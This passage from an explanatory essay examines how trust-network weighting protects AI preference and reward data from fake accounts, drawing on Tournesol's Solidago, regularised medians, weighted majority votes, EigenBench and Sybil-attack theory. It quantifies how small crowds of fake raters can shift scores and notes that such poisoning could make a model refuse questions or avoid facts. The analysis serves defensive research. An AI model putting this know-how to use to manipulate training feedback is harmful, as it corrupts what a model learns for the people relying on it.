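It then makes m as large as this limit allows, up to 1. If a person rates a video privately, the rating counts half as much as a public one.

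In a small group, the minimum vote nearly cancels the effect of trust. Take the four people from the earlier example, with A as the only seed and the same vouches as before, and suppose all four rate one video in public:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 0.815 | 0.093 | 0.104 | 0.011 |
| Vote | 0.815 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

If trust alone determined the weights, A would have about 80% of the total, and the effective number of judges would be 1.5. The minimum vote raises that number to almost exactly 4.

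That is good for fairness when the four are real people. It is bad for security, because D would get the same vote if D were fake. The next table shows what a crowd of fake accounts with no trust at all can get on one video when the other raters all have a trust score of 1:

| Fully trusted raters | Votes for the fake crowd | Total votes | Crowd's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
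| 1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 68% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 43% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 23% |
| 50 | 7.0 | 57.0 | 12% |
| 500 | 52.0 | 552.0 | 9% |

The crowd holds a clear majority when there is one trusted rater but has lost its majority when there are three. Its share never falls below one eleventh, because the allowance grows with the trusted total.

On a video with fifty fully trusted raters, seven fake accounts get a full vote each, and adding more fakes doesn't increase the total. The limit thus stops an attacker from gaining more voting power by making thousands of accounts, but does little against someone who makes a handful. Thousands of fakes could still dilute the votes of genuine newcomers, who share the same allowance. If 699 fakes and one real newcomer rated that video, the newcomer's vote would be worth 0.01.

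Attackers therefore have little reason to exploit the trust network on videos that few people have rated. The careless vouch described above would give the fakes 0.65 votes in total, while the minimum vote gives them at least 2 without any vouch. Such videos may well be the norm on Tournesol. *Tournesol* (2022, later updated), an earlier version of the Solidago paper, reports that about 7,000 contributors had made 137,000 comparisons of 27,000 videos by August 2023. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video had appeared in about ten comparisons. One person often compares the same video several times, so the average video had fewer than ten raters, and not all of them were trusted.

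These figures show that volunteers will supply comparisons to a trust-weighted system for years, but they don't measure how well the weights resist manipulation by a determined attacker.

### From comparisons to personal scores

The damage a majority of fake votes can do depends on how Solidago combines votes, which in turn depends on what each vote contains.

On Tournesol, a volunteer moves a slider toward the better video, so a comparison records the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Ordinary Bradley-Terry handles only wins and losses. Solidago uses a generalised version that accepts any position on the slider. If d is the difference between two videos' scores, and the slider runs from −1 to 1, the model expects an average position of

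$$\coth(d) - \frac{1}{d}$$

A difference of 1 gives an expected position of 0.31, and a difference of 3 gives 0.67. The model also assumes that scores cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 7, which keeps them finite when someone has made only a few comparisons.

That assumption is weak, so one comparison can produce extreme scores. If a new user compares two videos and pushes the slider all the way to one side, the model gives the videos scores of about +5 and −5 for that user. A user who moves the slider cautiously might never produce a gap that wide.

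The scaling step corrects for such differences in style. It compares two users on the videos both have scored. If one user's scores for these videos are consistently twice as far apart as the other's, it shrinks the first user's scores or stretches the second's. It first scales up to 100 of the more active users against one another, then uses them as the reference for everyone else. Its estimators limit the effect of any single user, because otherwise an attacker with strange scores could distort the scale of everyone compared with them. Finally, Solidago shifts all the scores so that zero lies at the 15th percentile, and divides them by a measure of their spread.

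Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues developed much of the theory behind this in *Robust Sparse Voting*. Most items get scores from only a small fraction of voters, and they point out that this sparsity amplifies the effect of both biased and malicious voters. A harsh rater who sees only good videos can make them look worse than bad videos seen by generous raters. They wanted a method that, when enough people vote, recovers any preference that all voters share, even if voters use different scales and each scores only a few items. They also wanted to prevent any voter from changing an item's score by more than a fixed amount, which the designer can choose.

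### How far fake votes can move a score

Averages and medians both fail the second condition. Suppose one fully trusted person gives a video −1, and then a crowd of fake accounts with 2.1 votes in total gives it +5. The weighted average jumps from −1 to about 3.1, and the weighted median to 5, because the crowd has most of the votes.

Allouah and colleagues fix this by adding a pull toward zero. Their regularised median is the number z that minimises

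$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n v_n\,|x_n - z|$$

where x_n is the score from person n and v_n is that person's vote. Each voter pulls z toward their own score with a force equal to their vote, however far away the score is. The first term pulls z back toward zero with a force of z/L. When z comes to rest between people's scores, the forces balance and

$$z = L \times (\text{votes for higher scores} - \text{votes for lower scores})$$

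One full vote can therefore move the result by at most L, which Tournesol sets at 0.1. In the example, the trusted person alone produces a score of −0.1 instead of −1. After the attack, the score is 0.1 × (2.1 − 1) = 0.11. The crowd moves the score by 0.21, or roughly 20 points on the public scale from −100 to 100. This is much less than with an average or a median, but it still turns a slightly negative score into a slightly positive one. Making the fake scores more extreme wouldn't help the crowd.

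The drawback is that honest votes also have little effect at first. Ten fully trusted people who all love a video can raise its score to at most 1. This is a reasonable tradeoff for Tournesol, because a video that few people have rated stays close to its default score.

The crowd's maximum effect grows with its votes. On a video with fifty fully trusted raters it has 7, so it could in theory shift the score by 0.7. Whether it can do so depends on how much the honest raters disagree:

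| Scores from 50 honest raters | Result before | Result after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from −1 to +1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Fake raters have no effect on the score when all the honest raters agree, but when honest raters are evenly split and nobody is in the middle, only the pull toward zero holds the score in place. A small group of fakes is therefore most effective on the most contested items. In AI feedback, these would include many of the questions people are most tempted to manipulate, such as politics or how much the model should flatter people.

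By default, however, Tournesol uses the 20th percentile rather than the median. About a fifth of the votes fall below this score, so a video does well only if a large majority of its raters like it. This makes it harder for fake votes to promote a video and easier for them to bury it. If the fifty honest raters' scores are spread evenly from −1 to +1, and we ignore the pull toward zero for simplicity, their 20th percentile is −0.6. Seven fake votes at the top raise it to about −0.54, while seven at the bottom lower it to about −0.82, a shift about four times as large.

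The difference is even greater on videos with few raters. To raise a 20th percentile at will, a crowd needs more than 80% of the votes, which, according to the table of votes, it can get only when there are no fully trusted raters. To lower it at will, the crowd needs just 20%, which it can get when there are 13 or fewer fully trusted raters. Once it has that share, only the pull toward zero limits how far it can lower the percentile.

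This is acceptable for a recommender, because it has plenty of other good videos to show. An AI model that learned from such scores would be easier to turn against a kind of answer than in favor of one. Attackers could use that to make the model refuse certain questions or avoid certain facts. A developer could go back to the median and accept more risk of unwanted promotion.

### What carries over to a reward model

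The trust step carries over unchanged. The theorem about vouches depends only on who vouches for whom, so it holds whether those people judge videos or AI answers.

Solidago needs accounts that last, and some of the largest collections of public preference data don't have them. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects preference data in French by letting people compare language models' answers. The site had more than 300,000 visitors between October 2024 and February 2026. It offered no pay, rankings or badges and did not require an account, and nobody can vouch for an anonymous visitor. Asking people to register, confirm an address and find others to vouch for them would surely drive many away, and those who stayed might be less typical of the public.

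Solidago's minimum vote would work poorly for chatbot feedback. It limits the influence of untrusted accounts on each video, which works because trusted people can rate the same video. But chatbot users write their own prompts, and most prompts occur only once. Suppose trusted judges compare answers to 10,000 prompts, with one vote per prompt. Attackers could then write 10,000 prompts of their own and have two fake accounts judge each one. No trusted judge sees these prompts, so the fake accounts get the full two votes they are allowed on each, or 20,000 of the 30,000 votes in the data. To prevent this, a developer would have to limit the votes of untrusted accounts across the whole dataset, or at least across each broad topic.

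Even then, the reward model would let votes on one prompt affect the scores of answers to other prompts. Solidago stores a separate number for every video, so an attacker has to rate a thousand videos to manipulate a thousand. A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, which lets it score answers that nobody has compared. Hostile comparisons about cooking could therefore change how it scores answers about medicine, and a limit on each prompt would not restrict that effect.

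A limited version of Solidago's guarantee does hold for a simple kind of reward model. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, so that r = θ·φ, and training adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the weighted loss. If the features of any two answers are at most a distance R apart, adding one comparison with weight w changes the reward gap between any two answers, on any prompt, by at most

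$$\frac{w R^2}{\lambda}$$

This follows because one comparison pulls on θ with a force of at most wR, while the penalty's opposing force grows by λ for each unit θ moves. The result plays the same role as L. With R = 1 and λ = 10, one full vote could move any gap by at most 0.1, as on Tournesol.

But the limit applies to each comparison rather than each judge. Someone who submits 300 hostile comparisons could in the worst case move a reward gap by 30, which is enormous. Honest judges' comparisons would prevent most of that shift, but only for features on which those judges had expressed a view. A developer could restore one vote per person by dividing each judge's weight by the number of comparisons they submit. The bigger problem is that most reward models learn their features as well as the weights on them, so the loss no longer has a single lowest point and the argument fails. A guarantee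 for a full language model would need a new proof, and it isn't clear that one exists.

Generalising can also break monotonicity, the property that when a judge prefers answer a to answer b, the score of a goes up and the score of b goes down. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* that many widely used systems, including large language models, don't guarantee this. Until their paper, the only methods proved to be monotone were generalised Bradley-Terry models like the one in Solidago, which can't score anything that nobody has compared.

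A reward model with one feature shows how it can fail. Suppose the reward is θ times the length of an answer in pages, with θ starting at zero. A judge prefers a one-page answer to a two-page answer, so training makes θ negative, say −0.5. The two-page answer now scores −1 and the one-page answer −0.5, so the model ranks the two correctly. But the preferred answer has lost half a point and now ranks below an empty page, which scores zero, although the judge never compared the two.

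In a system like this, an attacker might lower an answer's score by voting for it against a carefully chosen rival. Anyone checking the votes for a campaign against that answer would see only support. On Tournesol, an attacker who wants to lower a video's score has to vote against it, at least for personal scores, and those votes are visible.

Fageot and colleagues propose a class of linear models that can generalise while remaining monotone. The models use a description of each item, called an embedding, to carry information from compared items to uncompared ones. The proof requires the embeddings to meet certain conditions. In experiments, monotonicity was far from a general rule, and the new models improved accuracy, especially when there was little data. These results are encouraging for small reward models built on fixed embeddings, but they don't cover a language model whose embeddings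 change during training.

Even a proven limit on rewards would not limit what the model does, because reinforcement learning can magnify small differences in reward. With InstructGPT's drift penalty and reward scale, increasing one answer's reward lead over another by 0.21 would multiply the odds of the model giving that answer rather than the other by about 36,000 at the theoretical optimum.

The most practical option may be to keep Solidago as it is and put the reward model after it. Several judges would compare answers to the same prompts, Solidago would combine their votes into one score per answer, and the developer would train the reward model on those scores. Solidago's limits on fake votes would hold for every score in the training data, but not for the reward model's predictions about other answers. The developer would have to choose the prompts, so that attackers couldn't supply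 their own, and pay for many judgments of each answer. For most InstructGPT comparisons, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment. To keep fake votes below a quarter of the total, a developer would need at least nine fully trusted raters per item.

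## Are trusted people better judges?

Solidago limits what fake accounts can do, but it doesn't make trusted raters good judges. Trust-network weighting also depends on the assumption that people judge better if trusted people trust them. The evidence on this is indirect. The assumption is easiest to check on questions with a right answer, where a developer can measure each judge's accuracy.

### The best weights when one answer is correct

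Suppose one of two answers is correct, each is equally likely to be the correct one, and every judge independently picks it with a known probability p. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that a weighted majority vote is right most often when each judge's weight is

$$w = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Shapley and Grofman published the same rule in 1984, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. For any split of the judges between answers a and b, the proof compares the chance of that split if a is correct with its chance if b is correct. If a is correct, its supporters were right and its opponents wrong, so the chance of the split is the product of each supporter's probability of being right and each opponent's probability of being wrong. The chance if b is correct is calculated the same way. Dividing the first chance by the second gives e raised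 to the power of the weight for a minus the weight for b. The side with more weight is therefore more likely to be correct, and no rule can do better than always choosing it.

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a judge who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one judge at 90% outweighs five opposing judges at 60%, but not six. A judge who guesses at random gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so that judge's vote counts for the other answer.

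A single judge who is right 90% of the time is as accurate as a majority vote of about forty judges who are each right 60% of the time.

The weights don't need to be exact. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, work through five judges with accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. With equal weights, the group is right 82% of the time. With the optimal weights, the best judge outweighs the other four combined, so the group is right 90% of the time. They then let an evaluator who is right only 60% of the time set the weights, based on how often each judge agrees with the evaluator. If the evaluator's accuracy is q, a judge with accuracy p appears to have an accuracy of

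$$\hat p = qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

The evaluator estimates that the 90% judge is right only 58% of the time and the 60% judges 52%. These estimates are too close to 50%, but they keep the judges in the right order, and the group is still right 89.8% of the time. This is encouraging for trust networks, where the people who vouch for others are imperfect too. But an evaluator who is wrong more than half the time ranks the judges in reverse.

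Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that several imperfect evaluators can arrive at exactly the optimal weights by averaging their own, if the geometric mean of their estimates of each judge's odds of being right equals the true odds. They concede that this condition may often be unrealistic. It fails in their own model of agreement because every evaluator with an accuracy between 50% and 100% underrates good judges, so the errors don't cancel.

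When judges are about equally good, weights hardly matter. Three judges who are right 60%, 65% and 70% of the time reach the same decisions with optimal weights as with equal ones, because any two outweigh the third. Abramowitz and Mattei cite simulations by Baharad and colleagues in which optimal weights did not do much better than equal ones, and the difference depended on how much the judges' accuracy varied. Weighting may therefore add little if a developer has already screened its judges.

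In practice the accuracies are unknown. A judge who answers ten test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For small samples they analyze a cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which stays finite but can't take full advantage of one outstanding judge. A Bayesian version starts with an assumption about how accuracies are distributed. If it assumes that every accuracy is equally likely, the effect is to add one right and one wrong answer to each judge's record, so ten out of ten gives a weight of log 11, or about 2.4.

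Trust scores are calculated differently from these weights and need not match them. In the earlier four-person network with A as the seed, A's score was 6.3 times D's. That ratio would be right if A's accuracy were 90% and D's 59%, but the vouches contain no information about either person's accuracy. Abramowitz and Mattei mention an older proposal that comes closer because it has experts assess one another's competence. An eigenvector of those assessments supplies the weights.

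### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Developers can also estimate each judge's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts by treating the majority's answers as correct and scoring each judge against them. It then works out the probable answers again, giving more weight to judges who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

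Three judges are enough to see why this can work. Let x be twice a judge's accuracy minus one, so that a perfect judge has x = 1 and a guesser has x = 0. If two judges make independent errors, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their x values. Call this E. Then

$$x_1^2 = \frac{E_{12}\,E_{13}}{E_{23}}$$

Suppose three judges have true accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%. The first two agree 66% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 54%, so the three values of E are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The formula gives x₁² = 0.64, so x₁ is 0.8 or −0.8, which means the first judge is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

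Three judges who are usually wrong can agree with each other as often as three who are usually right, so agreement alone doesn't show which judges are reliable. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee studied this problem in 2011 for websites that use visitors' ratings to find abusive posts. They showed that no method can do better than guessing if nothing is known about the raters, but that knowing one rater who is right more than half the time is enough. That rater serves much the same purpose as a seed in a trust network.

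The method fails badly when judges make the same errors. Suppose the second and third judges are both right 60% of the time and always give the same answer, perhaps because they read the same newspaper. They agree with each other 100% of the time and with the judge who is right 90% of the time in 58% of cases. Because the formula infers accuracy from agreement, it puts these two at 100% accuracy and the better judge at 58%.

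AI judges share a lot of errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three datasets asked about the relationship between short texts, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The fourth, RewardBench, asked which of two AI answers was better. Kohli measured φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors, and calculated how many independent votes k judges are worth as k/(1 + (k−1)φ). On the first dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. The percentages show how often each method was right:

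| Dataset | Independent votes | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Weighted by accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority on MNLI. Weighting judges by accuracy hardly helped, even though Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. This may be partly because the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their weights were similar. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Using models from different companies did little to fix this, because in each of the three pairs with the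 most strongly correlated errors, the two models came from different companies.

This number of independent votes differs from the effective number of judges used so far, which depends only on the weights. Nine equally weighted judges have an effective number of nine, no matter how often they make the same mistakes.

People seem to share fewer errors. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three text datasets, although the right answer there was whatever most people chose. But a trust network doesn't pick people at random. If people vouch for former classmates, colleagues and political allies, the network could give most of the weight to people who make the same mistakes. A developer could check for this by giving highly trusted judges some test questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

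### Learning whom to trust during training

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, the method that can reverse a hostile expert's choices, estimates reliability while it trains the reward model. It gives each expert k a trust parameter α_k and changes the Bradley-Terry formula to

$$P(k \text{ prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(a) - r(b))\big)$$

If α_k is 1, this is the ordinary formula. When two rewards differ by 1, expert k picks the better option with probability p = σ(α_k). So α_k equals log(p/(1−p)), the weight Nitzan and Paroush derived.

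In early trials the parameters grew without limit, which stopped the reward model from learning. So the researchers restricted them to values between −1 and 1 and rescaled them so that the largest magnitude was always 1. They also reduced the influence of experts whose parameters were near zero.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* tested its method on simulated robots that had to run, open a door or sweep an object into a target area. Four simulated experts each compared different pairs of attempts, so the method could never compare two experts' answers on the same pair. Three experts were reliable and the fourth always gave the wrong answer. On the sweeping task, the method came close to training on the true reward, while training with equal weights failed to learn the task. Two existing methods that filter or smooth suspicious comparisons scored between the two. On the running task, the method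 did better than the alternatives but not as well as training on the true reward. Its advantage shrank when the fourth expert answered at random, and on the running task it then did about as well as the others.

A further test on a walking robot used five experts in various mixtures and between 500 and 10,000 comparisons. With mostly reliable experts, 500 to 1,000 comparisons were enough, while mixed groups often needed about 5,000. When hostile experts dominated, performance stayed low regardless of the amount of feedback. Some mixtures did well at 5,000 comparisons but worse at 10,000. The researchers suggest that early mistakes in the reward model steered later data collection in the wrong direction.

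A reliable majority matters because the method, like the three-judge formula, can't distinguish honest experts from saboteurs using their choices alone. Changing the sign of every reward and every trust parameter leaves all the predicted choices the same, so three honest experts and one saboteur fit the data exactly as well as three saboteurs and one honest expert. The method starts every parameter at 0.01, which slightly favors trust, and the majority then tends to determine which of the two solutions it reaches. In theory, a developer who knew that one expert was honest could choose the right solution without a majority. The proof that nothing else is ambiguous requires the comparisons to link all the items and the experts to share some comparisons. The experiments didn't meet the second condition, but the method still separated the experts correctly.

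These results may not carry over to people judging a chatbot. Real preference data can have thousands of judges who each make only a few comparisons, which is little data for estimating each judge's reliability. The researchers also acknowledge that using one number per expert is crude, because reliability can vary with the situation. They add that diverse preferences arise naturally in language-model training but are typically not a concern in robotics.

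### AI models that judge one another

*EigenBench* assumes that a model whose behavior better fits a set of values is also better at judging whether other models' behavior fits those values. Trust-network weighting relies on a similar assumption.

Two models answer the same prompt, and a third, the judge, compares the answers using a written list of criteria, such as one for kindness. The judge isn't shown which models wrote the answers, and those models aren't shown the criteria. The judge comments on each answer separately before choosing one or declaring a tie. It compares every pair in both orders, and if its choice reverses, the result counts as a tie.

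From these choices *EigenBench* estimates a strength s_ij, which is how highly judge i rates model j's answers, and λ_i, which is how readily judge i declares ties. It then computes how much i trusts j:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} + \frac{1}{2}\lambda_i \sum_{k \ne j} \sqrt{s_{ij}s_{ik}}}{\sum_l \big(s_{il} + \frac{1}{2}\lambda_i \sum_{k \ne l} \sqrt{s_{il}s_{ik}}\big)}$$

This is the estimated probability that i would choose j's answer as best if it saw all the models' answers at once and broke ties at random. A model's EigenTrust score is the share of time it would spend as judge if each judge handed over to the model whose answer it had just chosen as best.

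The researchers checked the trust scores against GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with known answers. They computed trust scores for 15 models without using the answers, then compared them with the models' test results. The two rankings disagreed on only 12 of the 105 pairs of models, a Kendall's tau of about 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings. A random ranking would match the test results this closely about once in a million tries.

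The judges as a group could therefore tell the stronger models from the weaker ones. But the test doesn't show that the eigenvector weights helped, because the weights were almost equal. They ranged from 0.048 to 0.076, so the effective number of judges was 14.8 out of 15. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which got 31% of the questions right, had about two thirds of the weight of Grok 3 Mini, which got 84%. A simple average of the judges' opinions would probably have given nearly the same ranking. The comparison also measures how well the models answer questions, whereas the assumption is about how well they judge.

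A separate experiment in *EigenBench* comes closer to measuring how well models judge. It counted how often a judge changed its choice to match the order of the answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this in 15% of pairs and GPT-4.1 Nano in 27%. But when four models judged one another by the principles Anthropic had published for Claude, GPT-4.1 Nano got more weight despite being less consistent, with a trust score about 1.5 times Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Two models are too few to prove much, and consistency is only part of good judgment, but comparisons of this kind would test the assumption properly.

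There is no answer key for kindness, so the researchers compared the models with seven people, some of them members of the team. Each person made about 400 judgments of eight models. The researchers converted each judge's choices into a set of trust shares and measured the distance between judges, from 0 for identical shares to 2 for no overlap. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The researchers concluded that models approximate human judgments about as closely as people approximate one another's. But their average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it is about 0.37, so the people were closer on average to the models than to one another. This result reflects how little the seven people agreed on kindness as much as it reflects the models' judgments.

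*EigenBench* also has a version with human seeds, which returns some of the trust to people's judgments in every round. With two people as seeds, the models' scores moved toward those of whichever person received more of this trust. Without seeds, most of the models' scores already lay between the two people's scores.

The researchers acknowledge that their assumption is more plausible for some traits than for others. In their example, a kind person may well notice kindness that others miss, but someone who rambles can still recognise a plain answer.

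### When trust means agreement

Some rating systems define a trustworthy person as one who agrees with the community. *Rating through Voting* (Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic, 2012) treats each possible rating of a product as a candidate in an election. A voter's trust is the total support for the ratings that voter has chosen, and each vote then counts in proportion to the voter's trust raised to a power. The calculation repeats until the results stop changing.

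They tried this on film ratings from the website MovieLens. The results were very close to the scores on the large film site IMDb, and where they differed, the difference was nearly always toward the professional critics on Rotten Tomatoes. This is some evidence that weighting by agreement can move a crowd toward expert opinion, if critics are experts on which films are good.

Powers below 1.5 did not protect well enough against unfair votes, while large ones marginalised many honest voters. Allahbakhsh and Ignjatovic used 2 for the films. Even that can be harsh when the same people keep disagreeing. Suppose six of the poem's ten judges prefer blunt criticism and four prefer gentle criticism, and they split the same way on every question. The blunt side starts with 1.5 times the gentle side's votes. It has 3.4 times as many after one round, 17 times after two, and 438 times after three. The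 gentle side has then lost practically all influence, although its members did nothing wrong. Real groups don't split so neatly, which softens the effect.

A trust network becomes a measure of agreement too if people vouch only for those they agree with.

### Eigenmorality and the bad majority

In his 2014 blog post *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether the mathematics of PageRank could identify good people. He started from a circular definition: a moral person cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. PageRank uses an eigenvector to resolve the same kind of circularity for web pages, so an eigenvector could also resolve it for morality.

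Tyler Singer-Clark, a student of Aaronson's, tested two versions of the score on a tournament of simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. "Eigenjesus" never rewards a player for being unkind, whereas "eigenmoses" rewards players for punishing bad ones. A program that always cooperated came top under eigenjesus but scored below the median under eigenmoses, where a program that retaliated only after two offenses came top. The program that always cheated came last under both.

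Aaronson then described a society in which both scores go wrong. 98% of its people are kind to one another and cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature. The 2% are kind to one another and hostile to the rest. On both scores, the 98% come out as almost perfectly good and the 2% as almost perfectly evil. One of the blog's readers asked whether such a calculation just finds the largest group of people who believe each other.

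EigenTrust would treat this society differently, because each person has the same amount of trust to give and a closed group keeps whatever trust starts inside it. If there were 100 such people, all of them seeds, and trust were spread evenly within each group, each person would score 1%. The minority would still lose every vote, but its share of the total trust would match its share of the population. If all the seeds belonged to the majority, the minority would score zero.

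One of Aaronson's several replies addressed the computer scientist Luca Trevisan's objection that the scores can't distinguish a crime syndicate that people hate for its crimes from an ethnic minority that people hate for being different. Aaronson proposed considering who started the conflict and what they knew at the time. A moral person would then be someone who starts conflicts only with people they have good reason to think immoral. He thought a definition like this could match most people's intuitions, at least in these simple games, but he had not worked it out.

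Another reply was about "eigendemocracy", Aaronson's name for making public decisions through a network of trust. He argued that majorities already get their way in ordinary democracies, so the question is whether a trust network would do better. If some members of the majority are tolerant and the others respect them, the tolerant members' weight helps the minority.

Even in a small network, a minority view can get more weight than the majority's. Suppose there are ten people, all seeds, with a restart probability of 0.2. Eight belong to a majority group and two to a minority, but Hana, one of the eight, sides with the minority. Each of the other seven gives half their trust to Hana and divides the rest among the other six. Hana gives half of her trust to the minority and half to the seven, and the minority trusts only her. The seven end up with 47% of the weight, Hana with 35% and the minority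 with 18%, so Hana and the minority win with 53% although the other seven people disagree with them. The weights would be the same if Hana were a demagogue and the two people her accomplices. Aaronson accepted that eigendemocracy will produce evil results if the public recognises people with evil beliefs as experts, and noted that democracy has the same problem.

Rebecca Newberger Goldstein's book *Plato at the Googleplex* raises a philosophical objection. In it, a programmer tells Plato that PageRank could settle what justice is, and Plato gets him to see that choosing one version of PageRank over another is already a moral choice. Aaronson agreed that no eigenvector can be the ultimate basis of morality, but replied that Google's ranking is useful even though its engineers needed some idea of importance before they could design it. That is a fair defense of a search engine, whose users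 can ignore a bad result, but a weaker one for an AI model used by millions of people, most of whom had no say in choosing the formula or the seeds.

A reader called Rahul raised what Aaronson considered the biggest problem with eigendemocracy, and Aaronson had no good answer. PageRank works because people mostly link to web pages for reasons other than raising the pages' rank. If a trust network existed only to make decisions, people could pick the outcome they wanted and then claim to trust whichever experts supported it. Aaronson concluded that the network would need another purpose that gave people a reason to be honest, and tentatively suggested Facebook. An AI developer would face the same problem if it asked people to vouch for judges solely to weight the judges' feedback. Records of whom people hire, cite or ask to review their work might show more accurately whom they trust, at least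 until people learned that those records also affected the model.

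## Fake identities

Every calculation so far has treated each account as a different person. Few websites can guarantee this, because opening a second account often takes only a minute and another email address. Trust-network weighting is meant to stop extra accounts from giving their owner extra influence. It largely works when no genuine person trusts those accounts, but fails when enough genuine people do.

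### Why a website can't keep fakes out

Douceur concluded in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a computer on a network can practically never tell whether two accounts belong to different participants unless a trusted authority certifies identities. Without one, the computer can test newcomers itself or let accepted accounts vouch for them, but Douceur proved that both methods let fake accounts in.

A useful test has to demand something that one participant can't supply twice, such as computing time. Suppose a website asks each new account to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop an hour. An attacker with a thousand times as much computing power can pass as a thousand people. If people can join at any time, the attacker can reuse the same machines every hour and have nearly nine million accounts after a year. To prevent this reuse, the website would have to test everyone simultaneously.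 It could instead make every account store a large file and keep checking that the file is still there, but the file would have to take up most of each participant's disk.

Vouching doesn't keep out fake identities if a fixed number of vouches is enough to get in. If a newcomer needs three, for example, an attacker who gets three accounts past the entry test can use them to vouch for any number of fakes.

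Even an attacker with no unusual resources can exploit vouching if members check newcomers at different times. If 3,000 honest members work in groups of three, and each group talks to a newcomer online for an hour before vouching, the attacker can talk to every group under a different name and end up with 1,000 accounts. Douceur's general formula for the number of fake accounts is the number of honest members divided by the number of vouches required.

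The authority can be informal. Douceur's examples include the organisations that issue internet addresses and the keys built into some hardware. He warns that a system relying on such an authority can become insecure when the authority changes its rules for unrelated reasons. Tournesol's list of vetted email domains relies on authorities of this kind, and would stop working if a listed university began giving each student unlimited addresses.

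Douceur's vouching results are for systems that either accept or reject each account and count every accepted account's vouching equally. Trust-network weighting is an easier task because it can accept fake accounts as long as all of one attacker's accounts together get little weight.

### Why the scores need seeds

In 2005, Cheng and Friedman proved that a reputation system cannot prevent users from gaining through fake identities if it is symmetric, meaning that its scores depend only on the pattern of links. As Traupman puts it, renaming the accounts must not change the scores. The original PageRank is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if every account is a seed.

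In the proof, the attacker copies the whole network by creating a fake of each existing account and linking the fakes to one another exactly as the originals are linked. No genuine person has to trust any of the fakes. Swapping every person with their copy leaves the pattern of links unchanged, so a symmetric system must give the most trusted person and their copy the same score. The attacker therefore controls an account tied for first place, even if their own account ranked near the bottom.

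In the four-person network with everyone as a seed, D had 13.1% of the weight. If D makes one copy of the network, the original and the copy each get 50%, and D controls 56.6% (the copy plus D's own account). Nine copies, or 36 fake accounts, give D over 91%.

Choosing fixed seeds prevents this, because a copy of a seed is not a seed. If A is the only seed and no genuine person trusts the copies, every copy scores zero.

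Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric systems are Sybil-proof, according to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. In a simple example, each link has a strength between 0 and 1, and a person's score is the highest product of strengths along any chain from the seed to that person. If genuine people trust only the attacker's main account, every chain to a fake must pass through that account, so no fake can score higher than it. Links from the fakes can't raise the main account's score either.

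This protects a ranking better than a vote. A hundred fakes could each score as high as the attacker's main account, and a system that added up their votes would give the attacker a hundred times the influence. A system that weights judges therefore has to limit the total score across all of an attacker's accounts. EigenTrust with fixed seeds has such a limit, although an attacker can use fakes to raise the score of a single account.

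Results in this field depend on how researchers define an attacker's gain. Seuken and Parkes proved in 2011 that reputation systems meeting three requirements can't prevent "strongly beneficial" Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that this result doesn't hold under a more rigorous definition of the benefit. A developer should therefore check that a theorem limits total voting weight before relying on it.

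### One person and ten fakes

In the earlier four-person network, with A as the seed and a restart probability of 0.2, D has 7.5% of the weight and trusts only A. D then stops trusting A, creates ten fake identities that trust D, and trusts only them. B still trusts D and doesn't know about the fakes.

Let G be the total score of D and the fakes. As before, B passes on 0.4B, or 0.16A, to D. The group also keeps 80% of its own trust in every round, because its members trust only one another. So

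$$G = 0.16A + 0.8G, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad G = 0.8A$$

B still has 0.4A and C has 0.56A. The scores add up to 1, so 2.76A = 1. A gets 36.2% of the weight, B 14.5%, C 20.3% and D's group 29.0%.

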